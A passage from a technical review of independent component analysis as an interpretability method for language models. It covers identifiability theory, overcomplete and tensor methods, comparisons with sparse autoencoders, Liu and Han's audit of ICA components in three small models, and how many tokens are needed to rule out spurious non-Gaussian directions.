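This does not conflict with the flat kurtosis in that example, because the theorem uses the whole distribution, not only its fourth moments. More generally, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) notes that the identifiability results require sources to be non-Gaussian, which is a weaker condition than nonzero kurtosis.

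As in the square case, the columns of the non-Gaussian sources remain unique when other sources are Gaussian, but the columns of two or more Gaussian sources are always ambiguous among themselves. Wang and Seigal showed that if exactly one source is Gaussian and A is in general position, the data also determine that source's column when k is at most d(d − 1)/2, which is 294,528 for d = 768. The data do not determine it when k exceeds d(d − 1)/2 by more than one.

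Their smallest counterexample has two dimensions and three sources, the third of which is Gaussian. The mixing matrix has columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing (1, 1) with (1, 2) and adjusting the sources gives exactly the same distribution. This matters little for interpretability, since the features of interest are presumably not Gaussian.

All of these results assume independent sources, and none of them covers how difficult the estimation is. In *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026) generalised the 120-degree example to any number of equally spaced directions in a plane, with symmetric sources. For ten sources, even when everything except one overall rotation angle is known, an estimator needs at least about 60 million samples to find that angle to within 4.5 degrees three times out of four. Ten directions in two dimensions is an extreme case, so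 the figure does not carry over to a layer with 768 dimensions, but it does show that a uniqueness theorem alone is no reason to expect success from a finite sample.

### Fourth-cumulant tensors

FastICA uses whitening to reduce the problem to finding a rotation. Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019), in *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, explain that this fails when there are more features than dimensions (k > d), because the columns of a mixing matrix with more columns than rows cannot all be perpendicular. Overcomplete ICA therefore needs another approach.

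One is to use the fourth cumulant tensor, a d × d × d × d array that contains the fourth-order information for all directions together. For independent sources it equals

κ₄ = Σ λᵢ aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ⊗aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the direction of source i and λᵢ is its fourth cumulant (the excess kurtosis, if the source has variance one). FastICA with kurtosis looks for the peaks of this sum one direction at a time. A tensor method instead solves for all k terms, which need not be perpendicular.

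Recovery is possible only if the tensor has at least as many distinct entries as there are unknowns. In two dimensions the tensor has five distinct entries, but three directions and their weights have six unknowns. This leaves one degree of freedom, which is the rotation in the 120-degree example. With d = 768 the tensor has about 14.6 billion distinct entries, and 7,680 directions have about 5.9 million unknowns. The uniqueness theorem that Wang and Seigal use covers typical sums of fewer than (d + 1)(d + 2)(d + 3)/24 terms, or about 19 million here. Fourth moments therefore fail in the plane because it has so few dimensions, and this failure would not occur for features in general position in a wide layer.

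A uniqueness result does not provide an algorithm for finding the features. Many existing methods require the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ to be linearly independent, which limits k to d(d + 1)/2. Computation is the more serious limit. For d = 768, the full tensor has about 348 billion entries. FOOBI, a fourth-cumulant algorithm that Podosinnikova and colleagues found to work well in practice, requires memory that grows as d⁴k², which is about 2 × 10¹⁹ numbers for k = 7,680.

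### A semidefinite relaxation

Podosinnikova and colleagues avoid the fourth moments. Their algorithm, OverICA, first chooses a vector t, gives every sample a weight proportional to exp(tᵀx), and computes the covariance matrix of the reweighted data. If the sources are independent, the result is

C(t) = Σ ωᵢ(t) aᵢaᵢᵀ.

Changing t changes the coefficients ωᵢ but not the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ. Repeating the calculation for more than k values of t gives the space that these matrices span.

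The second step is to find the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ within that space. The algorithm picks a matrix G, then searches the space for the matrix with trace one and no negative eigenvalues that has the largest inner product with G. This is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. If the solution is one of the aᵢaᵢᵀ, its leading eigenvector is a source direction, and other choices of G lead to other directions.

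Podosinnikova and colleagues conjecture, from simulations with exact knowledge of the space, that this works for random directions up to about k = d²/4. They prove a weaker bound, k < (2 − ε)d log d for any fixed ε > 0, as d grows. For d = 768, the two bounds are about 147,000 and 10,200. Even the proven bound exceeds ten features per dimension, although the theorem holds only in the limit of large d.

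Their experiments were much smaller. With 15 dimensions, 30 sources and up to 210,000 samples, OverICA had slightly lower errors than FOOBI and Fourier PCA, another overcomplete algorithm. They also extracted 150 directions from 6.76 million image patches of 49 pixels each, but nobody knows the true directions for photographs. The extraction took about two hours on a laptop. OverICA may scale to larger problems, since its memory use grows only in proportion to kd². Apart from their size, language model activations would be a harder test because the weights exp(tᵀx) grow so quickly that a few extreme tokens could dominate the averages.

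### Duplicate directions

A simpler approach is to keep the ICA contrast, look for more than d directions, and penalise overlap between them instead of requiring them to be perpendicular. A common penalty is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between all pairs of directions, but Livezey, Bujan and Sommer (2018) showed in *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference* that it does not prevent duplicates. Reconstruction ICA, a well-known overcomplete method, penalises reconstruction error instead, but on whitened data the two penalties are equivalent.

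The problem appears even with four directions in a plane, arranged as two perpendicular pairs with the second rotated by an angle θ from the first. The squared cosines between the pairs add up to 2cos²θ + 2sin²θ = 2, so the penalty is the same at every θ, including θ = 0, where the second pair is an exact copy of the first. Livezey and colleagues proved that whenever k is a multiple of d, repeated copies of one perpendicular basis are among the global minima of this penalty. They proposed several fixes, including replacing the squares with fourth powers. The sum then becomes 2cos⁴θ + 2sin⁴θ, which falls from 2 at θ = 0 to 1 at 45 degrees, so minimizing the penalty moves the copies apart.

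The repairs helped, but Livezey and colleagues concluded that linear methods can recover only moderately overcomplete dictionaries. They generated 32-dimensional data from known directions, with a fixed number of sources active in each sample. With twice as many sources as dimensions and 12 active at a time, every method recovered the directions well. As the number of sources increased, all the ICA methods eventually failed, while sparse coding continued to work. Sparse coding searches for a small set of active directions separately for each sample, so a direction that already explains part of the sample reduces the need for others that overlap with it. ICA cannot make this adjustment because it computes each score as a fixed linear function of the data.

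### Sparsity in place of independence

Sparse autoencoders come from the sparse coding tradition, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Podosinnikova and colleagues point out that standard sparse coding is equivalent to maximum-likelihood ICA with sources that follow a Laplace distribution, which is sharply peaked at zero and has heavy tails. Unlike ICA, sparse dictionary learning allows features to depend on each other, but it requires that few of them be active at each token.

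This is an advantage for language. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) found in *Beyond independent component analysis* that ICA's independence assumption can be weakened to pairwise mean independence, but no further without losing identifiability. Pairwise mean independence requires that the mean of one source not depend on the value of another. The earlier example of French text and French articles violates even this weaker condition, because the French feature averages 0.02 over all tokens and 1 at French articles.

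Sparsity also helps recover the values s when A is known. When the three directions are 120 degrees apart, they add up to zero, so the activation is the same whether all three features are on or all are off. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder can tell these cases apart if both are allowed. But with p = 0.01, all three are on at only one token in a million, so assuming that they are all off is almost always correct.

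In larger spaces, the type of decoder matters. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions needed to read every combination of r active features out of k grows almost as r² for a single linear map, while sparse optimisation needs about r log(k/r) if the directions are suitably spread out. With 77 of 7,680 features active, r² is about 5,900 and r log(k/r) is about 350. Both expressions leave out constants, and the lower bound for linear maps covers only smaller r, so the comparison with d = 768 is rough, but it suggests that a sparse decoder could recover values that ICA's linear scores cannot. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which is less powerful than solving an optimisation problem for every token.

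When A is unknown, sparsity can make the feature directions visible. In the 120-degree example, 99% of the tokens with any feature on have exactly one on, so nearly all the data lie on three rays from the origin. A scatter plot would clearly show these directions, although kurtosis cannot distinguish them. This would not work in the large example, because dozens of features are on at almost every token.

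The guarantees for SAEs are therefore limited. Shi and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who proved that a variant of the SAE recovers the features if the activations follow a particular statistical model. But Cui and colleagues (2025) found that, in the cases they analysed, the optimal SAE recovers the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions. Tang and colleagues (2026) showed that the training objectives can have solutions that do not match the true features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations accurately using the wrong directions, so agreement between ICA and an SAE is weaker evidence than agreement between ICA and known features.

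### Querying the model instead of sampling it

Allen Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, proved a much stronger recovery theorem that needs neither sparsity nor independence. It concerns a function of the form

f(x) = Σ σᵢ(vᵢᵀx),

where each unit vector vᵢ is a feature direction and σᵢ describes how the output responds to that feature. The number of features k can exceed d. The theorem requires that no two directions be nearly parallel and that each response have a bounded slope. The algorithm may choose any input x and observe f(x) with a small error.

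Under these conditions, the algorithm finds every direction whose response is measurably nonlinear, up to sign and within a chosen accuracy. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, k, the inverse of the smallest angle and the inverse of the allowed error. Linear responses have to be excluded because v₁ᵀx + v₂ᵀx is the same function as (v₁ + v₂)ᵀx, so the two directions can't be recovered separately. The proof uses the fact that the Fourier transform of a single term σᵢ(vᵢᵀx) is zero except on the line through the origin along vᵢ, so the transform of f is concentrated on k lines. The algorithm locates these lines by repeatedly narrowing down the regions that contain them.

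This does not provide a guarantee for ICA, because ICA works from a fixed sample of activations and cannot choose its inputs. Allen Liu notes substantial evidence that no efficient general algorithm exists for learners that observe only random inputs and their outputs, even for much simpler versions of the problem. ICA has even less information, since it uses no outputs.

The theorem also describes the input directions that a function depends on, while ICA looks for directions that were added together to form an activation. In a trained network, these may be related but aren't necessarily the same. A researcher with access to a model's weights could make such queries by setting the activations at one layer and recording the effect on a later one. The theorem would apply only if that effect were very close to a sum of responses, each to a single direction. The layers of a language model also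 compute interactions between features, which such a sum leaves out.

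## What has it found in language models when given a large sample?

No recovery theorem covers a trained language model, so the only way to learn what ICA finds in one is to try it. Researchers first applied ICA to word embeddings, then to the hidden states of language models, and in 2026 Liu and Han published a much more detailed study of three small models. The language model studies used large samples, with at least a few hundred activations per dimension searched.

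### Word embeddings

Embeddings are simpler than activations because each word has the same vector in every context. Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, trained 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings on a large corpus of news and parliamentary proceedings. Word2vec is a small network that learns a vector for each word from the words around it. They ran an off-the-shelf version of FastICA on the vectors, treating each word in the vocabulary as one sample.

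Musil and Mareček used the word intruder test to measure whether the components meant anything. The annotator sees the four words with the most extreme scores on one side of a component, plus a fifth from near the top of a different component. If the four belong together, the fifth should be easy to spot. Three people took the test for both sides of all 512 components, and two language models did the same. The table gives the number of intruders found out of 1,024, of which guessing would find about 205.

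| Annotator | Original word2vec dimensions | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of three) | 317 | not tested | 426 |
| GPT-3.5 | 292 | 274 | 467 |
| GPT-4 | 273 | not tested | 524 |

If people always find the intruder when the other words belong together and guess when they don't, 426 correct answers correspond to about 276 coherent sides for ICA, compared with about 140 for the original dimensions. Usually only one side of a component has a meaning, so roughly half of the 512 components were coherent. This agrees fairly well with a cruder measure. For about 360 components, most of the words that scored higher on that component than on any other lay on the same side. Musil and Mareček suspect that the remaining components are mostly noise, which ICA must return if there are fewer sources than components.

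Many of the coherent components were narrow. One responded to basketball scores and another to the surnames of famous people called David, which presumably reflects the news in the corpus. Components could also be combined by multiplying their scores. In embeddings trained on fiction, the words with the highest product of "sound" and "animals" scores included "growl", "barking" and "purr". These examples were hand-picked, though.

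FastICA starts from random vectors, so Musil and Mareček also compared two runs on the same embeddings. A large proportion of the components in one run correlated strongly with exactly one component in the other, though they don't report the proportion. Both runs used the same words, so the comparison doesn't show whether a different sample would produce similar components.

Comparing embeddings trained on different data is a harder test. Musil and Mareček (2024), in *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features*, cite two such studies. Yamagiwa and colleagues (2023) used ICA to find semantic structure that was consistent across languages, and between embeddings of words and of images. Li and colleagues (2024) confirmed the consistency within and across languages. This is probably the best evidence that ICA finds real structure in embeddings, because an accident of one sample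 would be unlikely to recur in another language. However, the evidence is about fixed word vectors, which do not change with context.

### Hidden states of Llama 3

Musil and Mareček then moved from embeddings to the hidden states of two language models, Llama 3 8B and 70B. They had the model generate about 94 million words of text and collected 250,000 distinct words that appeared at least five times. For each one, they ran the model on the phrase "The meaning of the word" followed by the word, and kept the last token's activation at layer 8. This gave 250,000 activations, which they reduced with PCA from 4,096 or 8,192 dimensions to 512 or 1,024 before running FastICA.

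GPT-4o named each component based on 30 of its most extreme words. Of the 512 components from the 70B model, more than 20 corresponded to particular languages, more than 15 to kinds of geographical object such as rivers or islands, and more than 40 to programming. More than ten grouped words by their first or last letters. A component for music appeared in both models, and again when Musil and Mareček searched 1,024 dimensions instead of 512.

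This shows that ICA can find recognisable word categories inside a modern language model, but not how often it does. GPT-4o will name almost any list of words, and some of its names, such as "Connected" and "Nonsense", suggest the list had no clear theme. Musil and Mareček did not repeat the intruder test on these components or compare them with components from another method. Every prompt was the same apart from the final word, so the components can't show how the model represents context. Reducing 8,192 dimensions to 512 keeps the directions with the most variance, so a feature with little variance could be lost before ICA begins.

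### An early comparison with sparse autoencoders

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used ICA as one of several baselines for their SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They studied Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers and d = 512. Because ICA converged slowly, they fitted it to only about 4 million residual stream activations, fewer than they used for the SAEs.

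They scored 150 directions per method at each layer with an automated procedure:

1. GPT-4 reads five text fragments on which the direction is highly active and writes a description of what activates it.
2. GPT-3.5 uses the description to predict the direction's activation at each token of ten other fragments, five of them highly active and five random.
3. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is the direction's interpretability score.

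The SAE directions scored far higher than ICA's in the early layers, but the gap narrowed with depth. At layer 4 the two methods were comparable, and in the final layer the SAE had almost no advantage over any baseline. ICA was the best of the baselines, which also included PCA, random directions and the model's own coordinates.

Cunningham and colleagues tested two possible reasons for the SAE's lead. The first was that the SAE had twice as many directions as dimensions, but SAEs with fewer directions than dimensions scored about as well. The second was that an SAE feature is zero at most tokens, while an ICA component has some score at every token, which could make ICA components harder to predict. To test this, they let only a fixed number of ICA components be active at each token, matching the average for an SAE. This accounted for only a small fraction of the difference. The remaining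 explanation is that the SAE found better directions, at least in the early layers of this model.

The score measures how well a short description predicts a direction's activations, not whether the model uses the direction. Cunningham and colleagues also tested causal effects by editing activations along a few directions at a time, but in that experiment they compared the SAE only with PCA, not with ICA.

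### Three changes to FastICA

Liu and Han argue that researchers have underestimated ICA, partly because standard FastICA is unreliable on language model activations. They point out that Cunningham and colleagues used an unoptimised implementation from scikit-learn, a general-purpose software library. Liu and Han's version runs on a GPU and changes the procedure in three ways.

The first change is row normalisation, which rescales every activation to length one to limit the influence of outliers. This discards any information contained in their original lengths.

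The second change concerns when to accept a fit. After each update, FastICA computes a limit value (LIM) for each component, which measures how far its direction has just moved. Liu and Han don't give a formula, but in scikit-learn it is essentially

LIM = 1 − |wᵀw⁺|,

where w and w⁺ are the unit vectors before and after the update. The absolute value is there because a change of sign doesn't matter. The usual rule accepts a fit only when the largest LIM is below a threshold, here 10⁻⁴, which means that no component turned by more than about 0.8 degrees in the last step. A single component that keeps oscillating can therefore cause the whole layer to fail. If the usual rule fails, Liu and Han accept the layer as long as 95% of its components are below the threshold. They keep the others but flag them as unstable. With 768 components, up to 38 could be flagged.

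The third change applies to layers that fail even this weaker rule. Liu and Han repeatedly halve the number of components and refit until the layer passes or only 16 components remain. Many layers pass with all d components, but some end up with far fewer.

The table shows how many of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small passed with all 768 components, using one million activations per layer.

| Activations | All components must converge | 95% is enough |
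|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2 | 6 |
| Row-normalised | 8 | 10 |

Normalisation and the weaker rule both helped, and the total number of iterations fell by about a fifth. Some of the gain comes from the weaker rule being easier to satisfy, but the comparison of eight layers with two is like for like.

A low LIM means only that the search has converged. FastICA can converge on a direction that reflects noise, or on one of several equally good directions, as in the example of three features in a plane. Liu and Han use "stable" to mean that a component converged within one run, which is a much weaker claim than saying it would reappear in another run or sample.

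### An audit of 150 random components

To find out how many components a person can interpret, Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each of their three models. They had fitted ICA separately on each layer, including the input embeddings, and drew from all of them. Expert annotators looked at the side of each component with the strongest score. They read its top examples, proposed a label, and tested the label with new prompts that should or should not activate the component. They revised the label if the results contradicted it.

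| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 of them with high confidence. Because the components were drawn at random, this result is much more informative than a selection of good examples. About two thirds of the components responded to a particular word, a short phrase or a surface form such as words containing the letter Z. Others followed broader patterns, such as immigration policy, the second half of an either/or construction, or a repeated identifier whose number goes up each time.

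A component can be very specific. One in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, labeled "gaming language", scored 16.4 at the word "by" in a sentence about healers who get overwhelmed by the damage, but −0.3 at "by" in a sentence with the same structure about a team overwhelmed by the workload. The annotators wrote both sentences as prompts, so they are a small test on text that was not used in the fit.

Liu and Han list the excess kurtosis of all 150 components. Only ten had an excess kurtosis below 2, and of these, six were unclear, three had low-confidence labels and one had a high-confidence label. Of the other 140, 126 had high-confidence labels. This is expected if ICA returns some nearly Gaussian leftovers to make up the required number of components. A researcher could therefore discard most of the unreadable components by their kurtosis, without looking at any text, at least when the sample is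 this large.

A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels with new pairs of prompts and scored each label from 0 to 10. The expert judged 121 labels to be supported and six partly supported, rejected none, and gave 112 a score of at least 8. However, the test was not blind, because the expert saw the original label before writing the prompts. The expert also suggested revised labels, some of which were much narrower than the originals. For example, "Scientific research, citation" scored 9 out of 10, but the expert's revised label was the full stop that ends a title in a list of scientific references.

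A larger problem is that Liu and Han did not have the annotators label random directions, principal components or SAE features by the same procedure as a control. We therefore don't know how many of those would also have received a confident label from annotators who could revise it until it fitted. The earlier intruder test did include such a comparison, and people found the intruder for 31% of the sides of the original word2vec dimensions, against 20% by guessing. We should therefore expect some arbitrary directions to seem meaningful, though this seems unlikely to account for a rate of 127 in 150.

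### How components describe a word

Liu and Han also looked at which components were strongest at particular tokens. In one paragraph, the word "bank" appears four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for a river's edge. At the input embedding, all four have the same components, because the embedding depends only on the word. In later layers of GPT-2 Small, their components differ, though no single component separates the two meanings. The first financial use has components for finance and organisations, while "bank" in "sitting on the grassy bank" has components for water, places and body posture.

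Several of the strongest components for the last use, in "then a bank of earth holding the river in place", are financial because the model processes text from left to right. At the word "bank", it has processed only a description of counters and vaults followed by "then a". A researcher has to interpret a component using only the text that the model had processed by that point.

In the embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B Base, "king" and "queen" are both strong on a component for royalty. "Queen" is also strong on one for women and one for the letter Q, while the strongest components of "king" include one for the letter K but none for men. The two words therefore differ by more than gender.

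### Sparse probing

Liu and Han ran two tests from SAEBench, a collection of benchmarks for SAEs, to check whether the components are useful, since labels show only that people can describe them.

Sparse probing measures whether a few features contain most of the information about a concept. To test for the concept of world news, for example, the benchmark averages each feature's activation over all the tokens in each news article. It then picks the few features whose averages differ most between world news and other news, trains a linear classifier on those features alone, and measures its accuracy on new articles. Each side of an ICA component can have its own meaning, so Liu and Han treated the positive and negative scores as two separate features.

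They used eight datasets and two layers of each model, and compared ICA with four alternatives:

- public SAEs;
- Matryoshka SAEs, which still work when one keeps only the first part of the dictionary, tested at one layer of Gemma 2 2B;
- ITDA (inference-time decomposition of activations), which builds a dictionary with little training;
- PCA.

ICA was competitive with the public SAEs in all three models and consistently better than PCA and ITDA. It also did better than the smaller Matryoshka dictionaries. Liu and Han present the results only as curves, so it is difficult to say how large the differences were.

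The comparison with PCA is the most informative. With all d components, PCA and ICA contain the same information, since each can be computed from the other by a linear transformation, so a classifier that used every component would do equally well with either. ICA's advantage with only a few components must therefore come from its choice of directions, which shows that non-Gaussian directions match these concepts better than high-variance ones do. The test may favor ICA somewhat, because it averages over whole articles, which suits components that respond to a topic throughout the text.

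### Removing a few components

The second test, targeted probe perturbation (TPP), measures whether one concept can be removed without disturbing others. The benchmark trains one classifier for each class, such as world news, sport and business. It then finds the N features most closely associated with one class, sets them to zero, and rebuilds the activation without them. A set of features gets a higher TPP score if this reduces the score of that class's classifier and a lower one if it also affects the other classifiers.

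Here Liu and Han compared ICA only with the public SAEs. When N was small or moderate, ICA did better in all three models. Removing a few components had a large effect on the target class and little effect on the others. As N increased, the SAEs matched ICA and in some cases did better.

Liu and Han attribute this to dictionary size. ICA can return 1,536 sides for GPT-2 Small, so N = 500 removes about a third of them, and damage to other concepts is hard to avoid. In an SAE with 16,000 features, N = 500 removes about 3%. A small N may also understate what an SAE can do, because an SAE can split one concept across many narrow features, and removing a few of them leaves the rest.

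The result supports using ICA for small, selective edits to an activation. But TPP measures the effect on classifiers, not on the text the model generates, and Liu and Han warn against relying on it alone because it can be sensitive to the benchmark's settings.

### Overlap with SAE directions

If ICA and SAEs both find the model's features, they should often agree. For each ICA component, Liu and Han looked for the SAE decoder direction at the same layer with the highest absolute cosine similarity. For the component, they used the direction it adds to the activation, which is the counterpart of an SAE's decoder direction and generally differs from the direction used to compute the component's score.

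The overlap was moderate in all three models and at most layers. Among the audited components, the middle example for each model had a cosine between 0.42 and 0.44 with its nearest SAE direction, an angle of about 64 degrees. The closest matches had cosines between 0.68 and 0.75, and the most distant had cosines between 0.08 and 0.10.

Among 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with it. SAE directions aren't random, so this is only a rough baseline for GPT-2 Small. But it suggests that a typical component is much closer to an SAE direction than chance would explain, and that the most distant components have no counterpart.

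A component and an SAE feature can behave similarly even when the cosine between their directions is only moderate. The component for "after" has a cosine of only 0.44 with the nearest SAE direction, yet that SAE feature is the most active in the whole dictionary at the token where the component is strongest. In the three most distant examples, the nearest SAE feature was inactive at the component's top token. Two of these components had only low-confidence labels and an excess kurtosis of 1 or less, so they may be noise. The third responds to the word "water", and the second expert supported its high-confidence label, so a missing SAE match is not enough reason to dismiss a component.

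Liu and Han suggest using the overlap to correct the labels of public SAE features. In Gemma 2 2B, a component they labelled "female-centered narrative" has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with an SAE feature whose public label is about positive affirmations and encouragement. That feature's activation was 99.5 on a sentence about a woman who is passionate about books, travel and beauty. It fell to 77.0 when they changed the woman to a man, and to 40.75 when they also changed his interests to cars and football. The public label looks incomplete, but changing the interests lowered the activation more than changing the gender did, so their own label may not be quite right either.

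In the sentence about depositing a check, the SAE features mostly peaked at one token, whereas several ICA components changed gradually over related words. Part of this difference arises because an SAE sets most features to exactly zero and ICA does not, so the gradual changes are only weak evidence that ICA finds broader features.

### Was the implementation to blame?

On raw activations from GPT-2 Small, FastICA met the usual convergence criterion in only two of 12 layers, so anyone who followed that criterion would have had little to study. This supports part of Liu and Han's explanation for ICA's poor reputation.

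It is much less clear that the implementation explains why ICA's components were less interpretable than those of SAEs. At least four of the ten layers that failed the usual criterion did so even though nearly all their components had converged. Cunningham and colleagues also had four times as many activations as Liu and Han, in fewer dimensions. ICA was the best of their baselines and matched the SAE at layer 4, so the fit can hardly have failed. Musil and Mareček obtained interpretable components with the same scikit-learn software, although from word embeddings, which may be easier.

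Scoring both versions of ICA by the same measure on the same model would be the decisive experiment, but Liu and Han did not do it. They did not run the automated interpretability score on their own components, or the audit and benchmarks on components from standard FastICA. The two studies differ in their models, SAEs and measures of success, so the better results in 2026 could have several causes.

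Barez and colleagues discuss both studies in their survey of interpretability research and also leave the question open. They suggest that the earlier results may be partly due to ICA's assumptions failing, since features probably depend on one another and outnumber the dimensions. Better convergence would not fix that. They say Liu and Han's findings could mean either that ICA is mainly a simple baseline or that it has substantial room for improvement, but they did not replicate the study.

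### Refits, held-out tokens and other gaps

Liu and Han don't report repeating the fit with different starting vectors or a different sample of tokens. They drew their million token positions with one fixed random seed. A component could therefore be readable, pass the convergence criterion and still be absent from a second fit. This matters more for the many components with subtler labels than for one that clearly responds to "after". It also matters less for the benchmark results, because they don't depend on any one component.

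Liu and Han also don't say whether they measured kurtosis on the same tokens they used for fitting. Both samples had one million positions from the same 10,000 documents. Even a separate random draw would have come from almost all the same documents. At no more than 1,024 tokens per document, the collection has at most about 10 million positions, so the two samples would have shared at least about a tenth of their tokens. The benchmarks and the annotators' prompts are better evidence because they used other texts.

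Liu and Han regard the limit of d components as the method's main weakness. They also note that they studied only the residual stream at each layer, not what attention or the other parts of a layer add to it. For layers with fewer than d components, editing an activation requires an approximate inverse, because the components no longer contain all the information in the activation.

The *Future projects* list on the ICA Lens website adds some practical open problems. The software loads all activations into memory, which becomes difficult for models with 27 billion parameters or more. Outside benchmark classifiers, nobody has yet shown that editing ICA scores is a practical way to steer what a model writes.

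The list also suggests that one could get around the limit of d components by fitting ICA separately on several collections of text and combining the results, since different texts might reveal different features. But two fits can also differ because of the random starting vectors or the choice of tokens, so one would first need to measure how much the components change between fits on the same kind of text.

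## How many tokens does it need?

The more dimensions ICA searches, the more easily it finds a direction that looks non-Gaussian by chance. The number of tokens needed to rule out these false directions depends on how non-Gaussian the real features are.

### The kurtosis of a single token

Suppose the activations are pure Gaussian noise with no features in them, and whitening has kept m dimensions. Each whitened coordinate has variance one, so the squared length of a whitened activation is about m. Now pick any one token and point w straight at it. That token's score is its own length, about √m, and its fourth power is m². The other tokens have no connection with w, so their scores are close to standard normal, with fourth powers that average 3. Over all n tokens this gives

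E[y⁴] ≈ 3 + m²/n,

so the excess kurtosis is about m²/n, even though the data contain nothing but noise. (The chosen token also affects the variance, but when n is well above m this correction is small.) A component that points at one token in this way is a spike artefact, and a fit to a million tokens has a million candidates for one.

| Fit | Dimensions searched (m) | Tokens or words (n) | m²/n |
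|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, Pythia-70M | 512 | 4,000,000 | 0.07 |
| Liu and Han, GPT-2 Small | 768 | 1,000,000 | 0.6 |
| Musil and Mareček, Llama 3 | 512 | 250,000 | 1.0 |
| Liu and Han, Gemma 2 2B with half its dimensions | 1,152 | 1,000,000 | 1.3 |
| Musil and Mareček, Llama 3 | 1,024 | 250,000 | 4.2 |
| Liu and Han, Gemma 2 2B with all its dimensions | 2,304 | 1,000,000 | 5.3 |

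Because m is squared, halving the number of dimensions lowers this noise level as much as quadrupling the number of tokens, but it also loses any feature in the discarded dimensions.

With ten features per dimension, a feature active at 1% of tokens has an excess kurtosis of about 0.8, which is barely above the noise level for GPT-2 Small and below it for Gemma 2 2B. Reducing the noise to about 0.08, a tenth of that kurtosis, would take about 7 million tokens for m = 768 and 66 million for m = 2,304. Features that overlap little with others need far fewer tokens. For m = 768, about 6,200 tokens reduce the noise level to 95, the kurtosis of a clean on/off feature active at 1% of tokens. About 2,000 tokens reduce it to 298, the kurtosis of the component for "after".

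These figures assume that all whitened activations have about the same length. A token whose whitened activation is three times as long as the rest would give a kurtosis 81 times the noise level, or about 48 for GPT-2 Small. Liu and Han's rescaling does not rule this out, because they rescale the activations before whitening, which changes their lengths again. So a kurtosis above m²/n does not prove that a component is more than a spike artefact.

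### How the contrast affects spike artefacts

Log cosh is far less vulnerable to spike artefacts than kurtosis. For m = 768 and a million tokens, a direction that points at one token changes the average of log cosh by about −0.0002. The superposed feature with a kurtosis of 0.8 has a similar kurtosis to that direction, but changes the average by about −0.008, forty times as much. Liu and Han used log cosh, so at their sample size, m²/n is more useful for judging the kurtosis of a component than for predicting what the search will find.

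Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, proved a related result. They study searches for the direction of lowest kurtosis, which can separate data into two clusters. Over all searched directions, they show that the gap between the sample kurtosis and the true kurtosis is very likely to be at most a constant times

√(L/n) + L²/n,

where L is roughly m log(3n). The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second has the same form as m²/n, apart from the logarithm. If one caps every score at a limit that grows slowly with n, the second term shrinks to about L/n, again apart from logarithms. The square therefore comes from a few extreme scores.

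This is an upper bound, so the actual error may be smaller. It assumes that the data's tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, up to a scale factor, and the bound's constant grows with the tenth power of that factor. Rare features have very heavy tails, so the bound is a better guide to how the error depends on m and n than to how large the error is.

### Components near the noise level

To compare the kurtosis of the 150 components that Liu and Han audited with the noise level m²/n, one needs to know m, the number of dimensions kept, for each layer. Their procedure halves m until a fit passes, so one can work out the possible values of m from the component numbers. In GPT-2 Small, ten of the 12 layers kept all 768 dimensions and the other two kept fewer, so the noise level is at most 0.6. The 49 labeled components all had a kurtosis of at least 3.0, five times that level. The one unlabeled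 component had a kurtosis of −1.1.

For Gemma 2 2B, the audit included 47 components from layers after the input embedding, none numbered above 890. If those layers had kept all 2,304 dimensions, about half the components should have been numbered above 1,152. The layers therefore almost certainly kept 1,152 dimensions or fewer, which puts the noise level for kurtosis at about 1.3 at most. Of the 47 components, 44 had a kurtosis at least about twice that. Two of the other three had only low-confidence labels, and the third, which responds to something happening at a stated time, had a high-confidence label but a kurtosis of 1.2.

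In Qwen 3.5 2B Base, one component is numbered 1,940, so the noise level at its layer is at least 3.8. Six of the 50 audited components had a kurtosis below 3.8, and none had more than a low-confidence label. Every component with a high-confidence label had a kurtosis of at least 5.0.

The components with good labels therefore tend to be the ones least likely to result from noise. The low-kurtosis components are more likely to be nearly Gaussian leftovers than spike artefacts, because spike artefacts would have higher kurtosis.

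### What is possible with unlimited computation

The noise level shows when a feature stands out from a single token. Even then, an algorithm's ability to find the feature depends heavily on how much computation it can use.

In *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, Auddy and Yuan (2023) studied the standard model with d independent sources in d dimensions, where the absolute value of each source's kurtosis lies between two fixed positive limits. They measured error by the sine of the angle between an estimated direction and the true one. With n samples, no method can have a worst-case expected error much below √(d/n), and they constructed a method that achieves this rate. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about d/ε² samples, a number that grows linearly with d.

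The method estimates kurtosis in a way that a few extreme samples cannot dominate, unlike the ordinary sample kurtosis. It compares this estimate over all directions, which is far too slow to compute even for a moderate number of dimensions.

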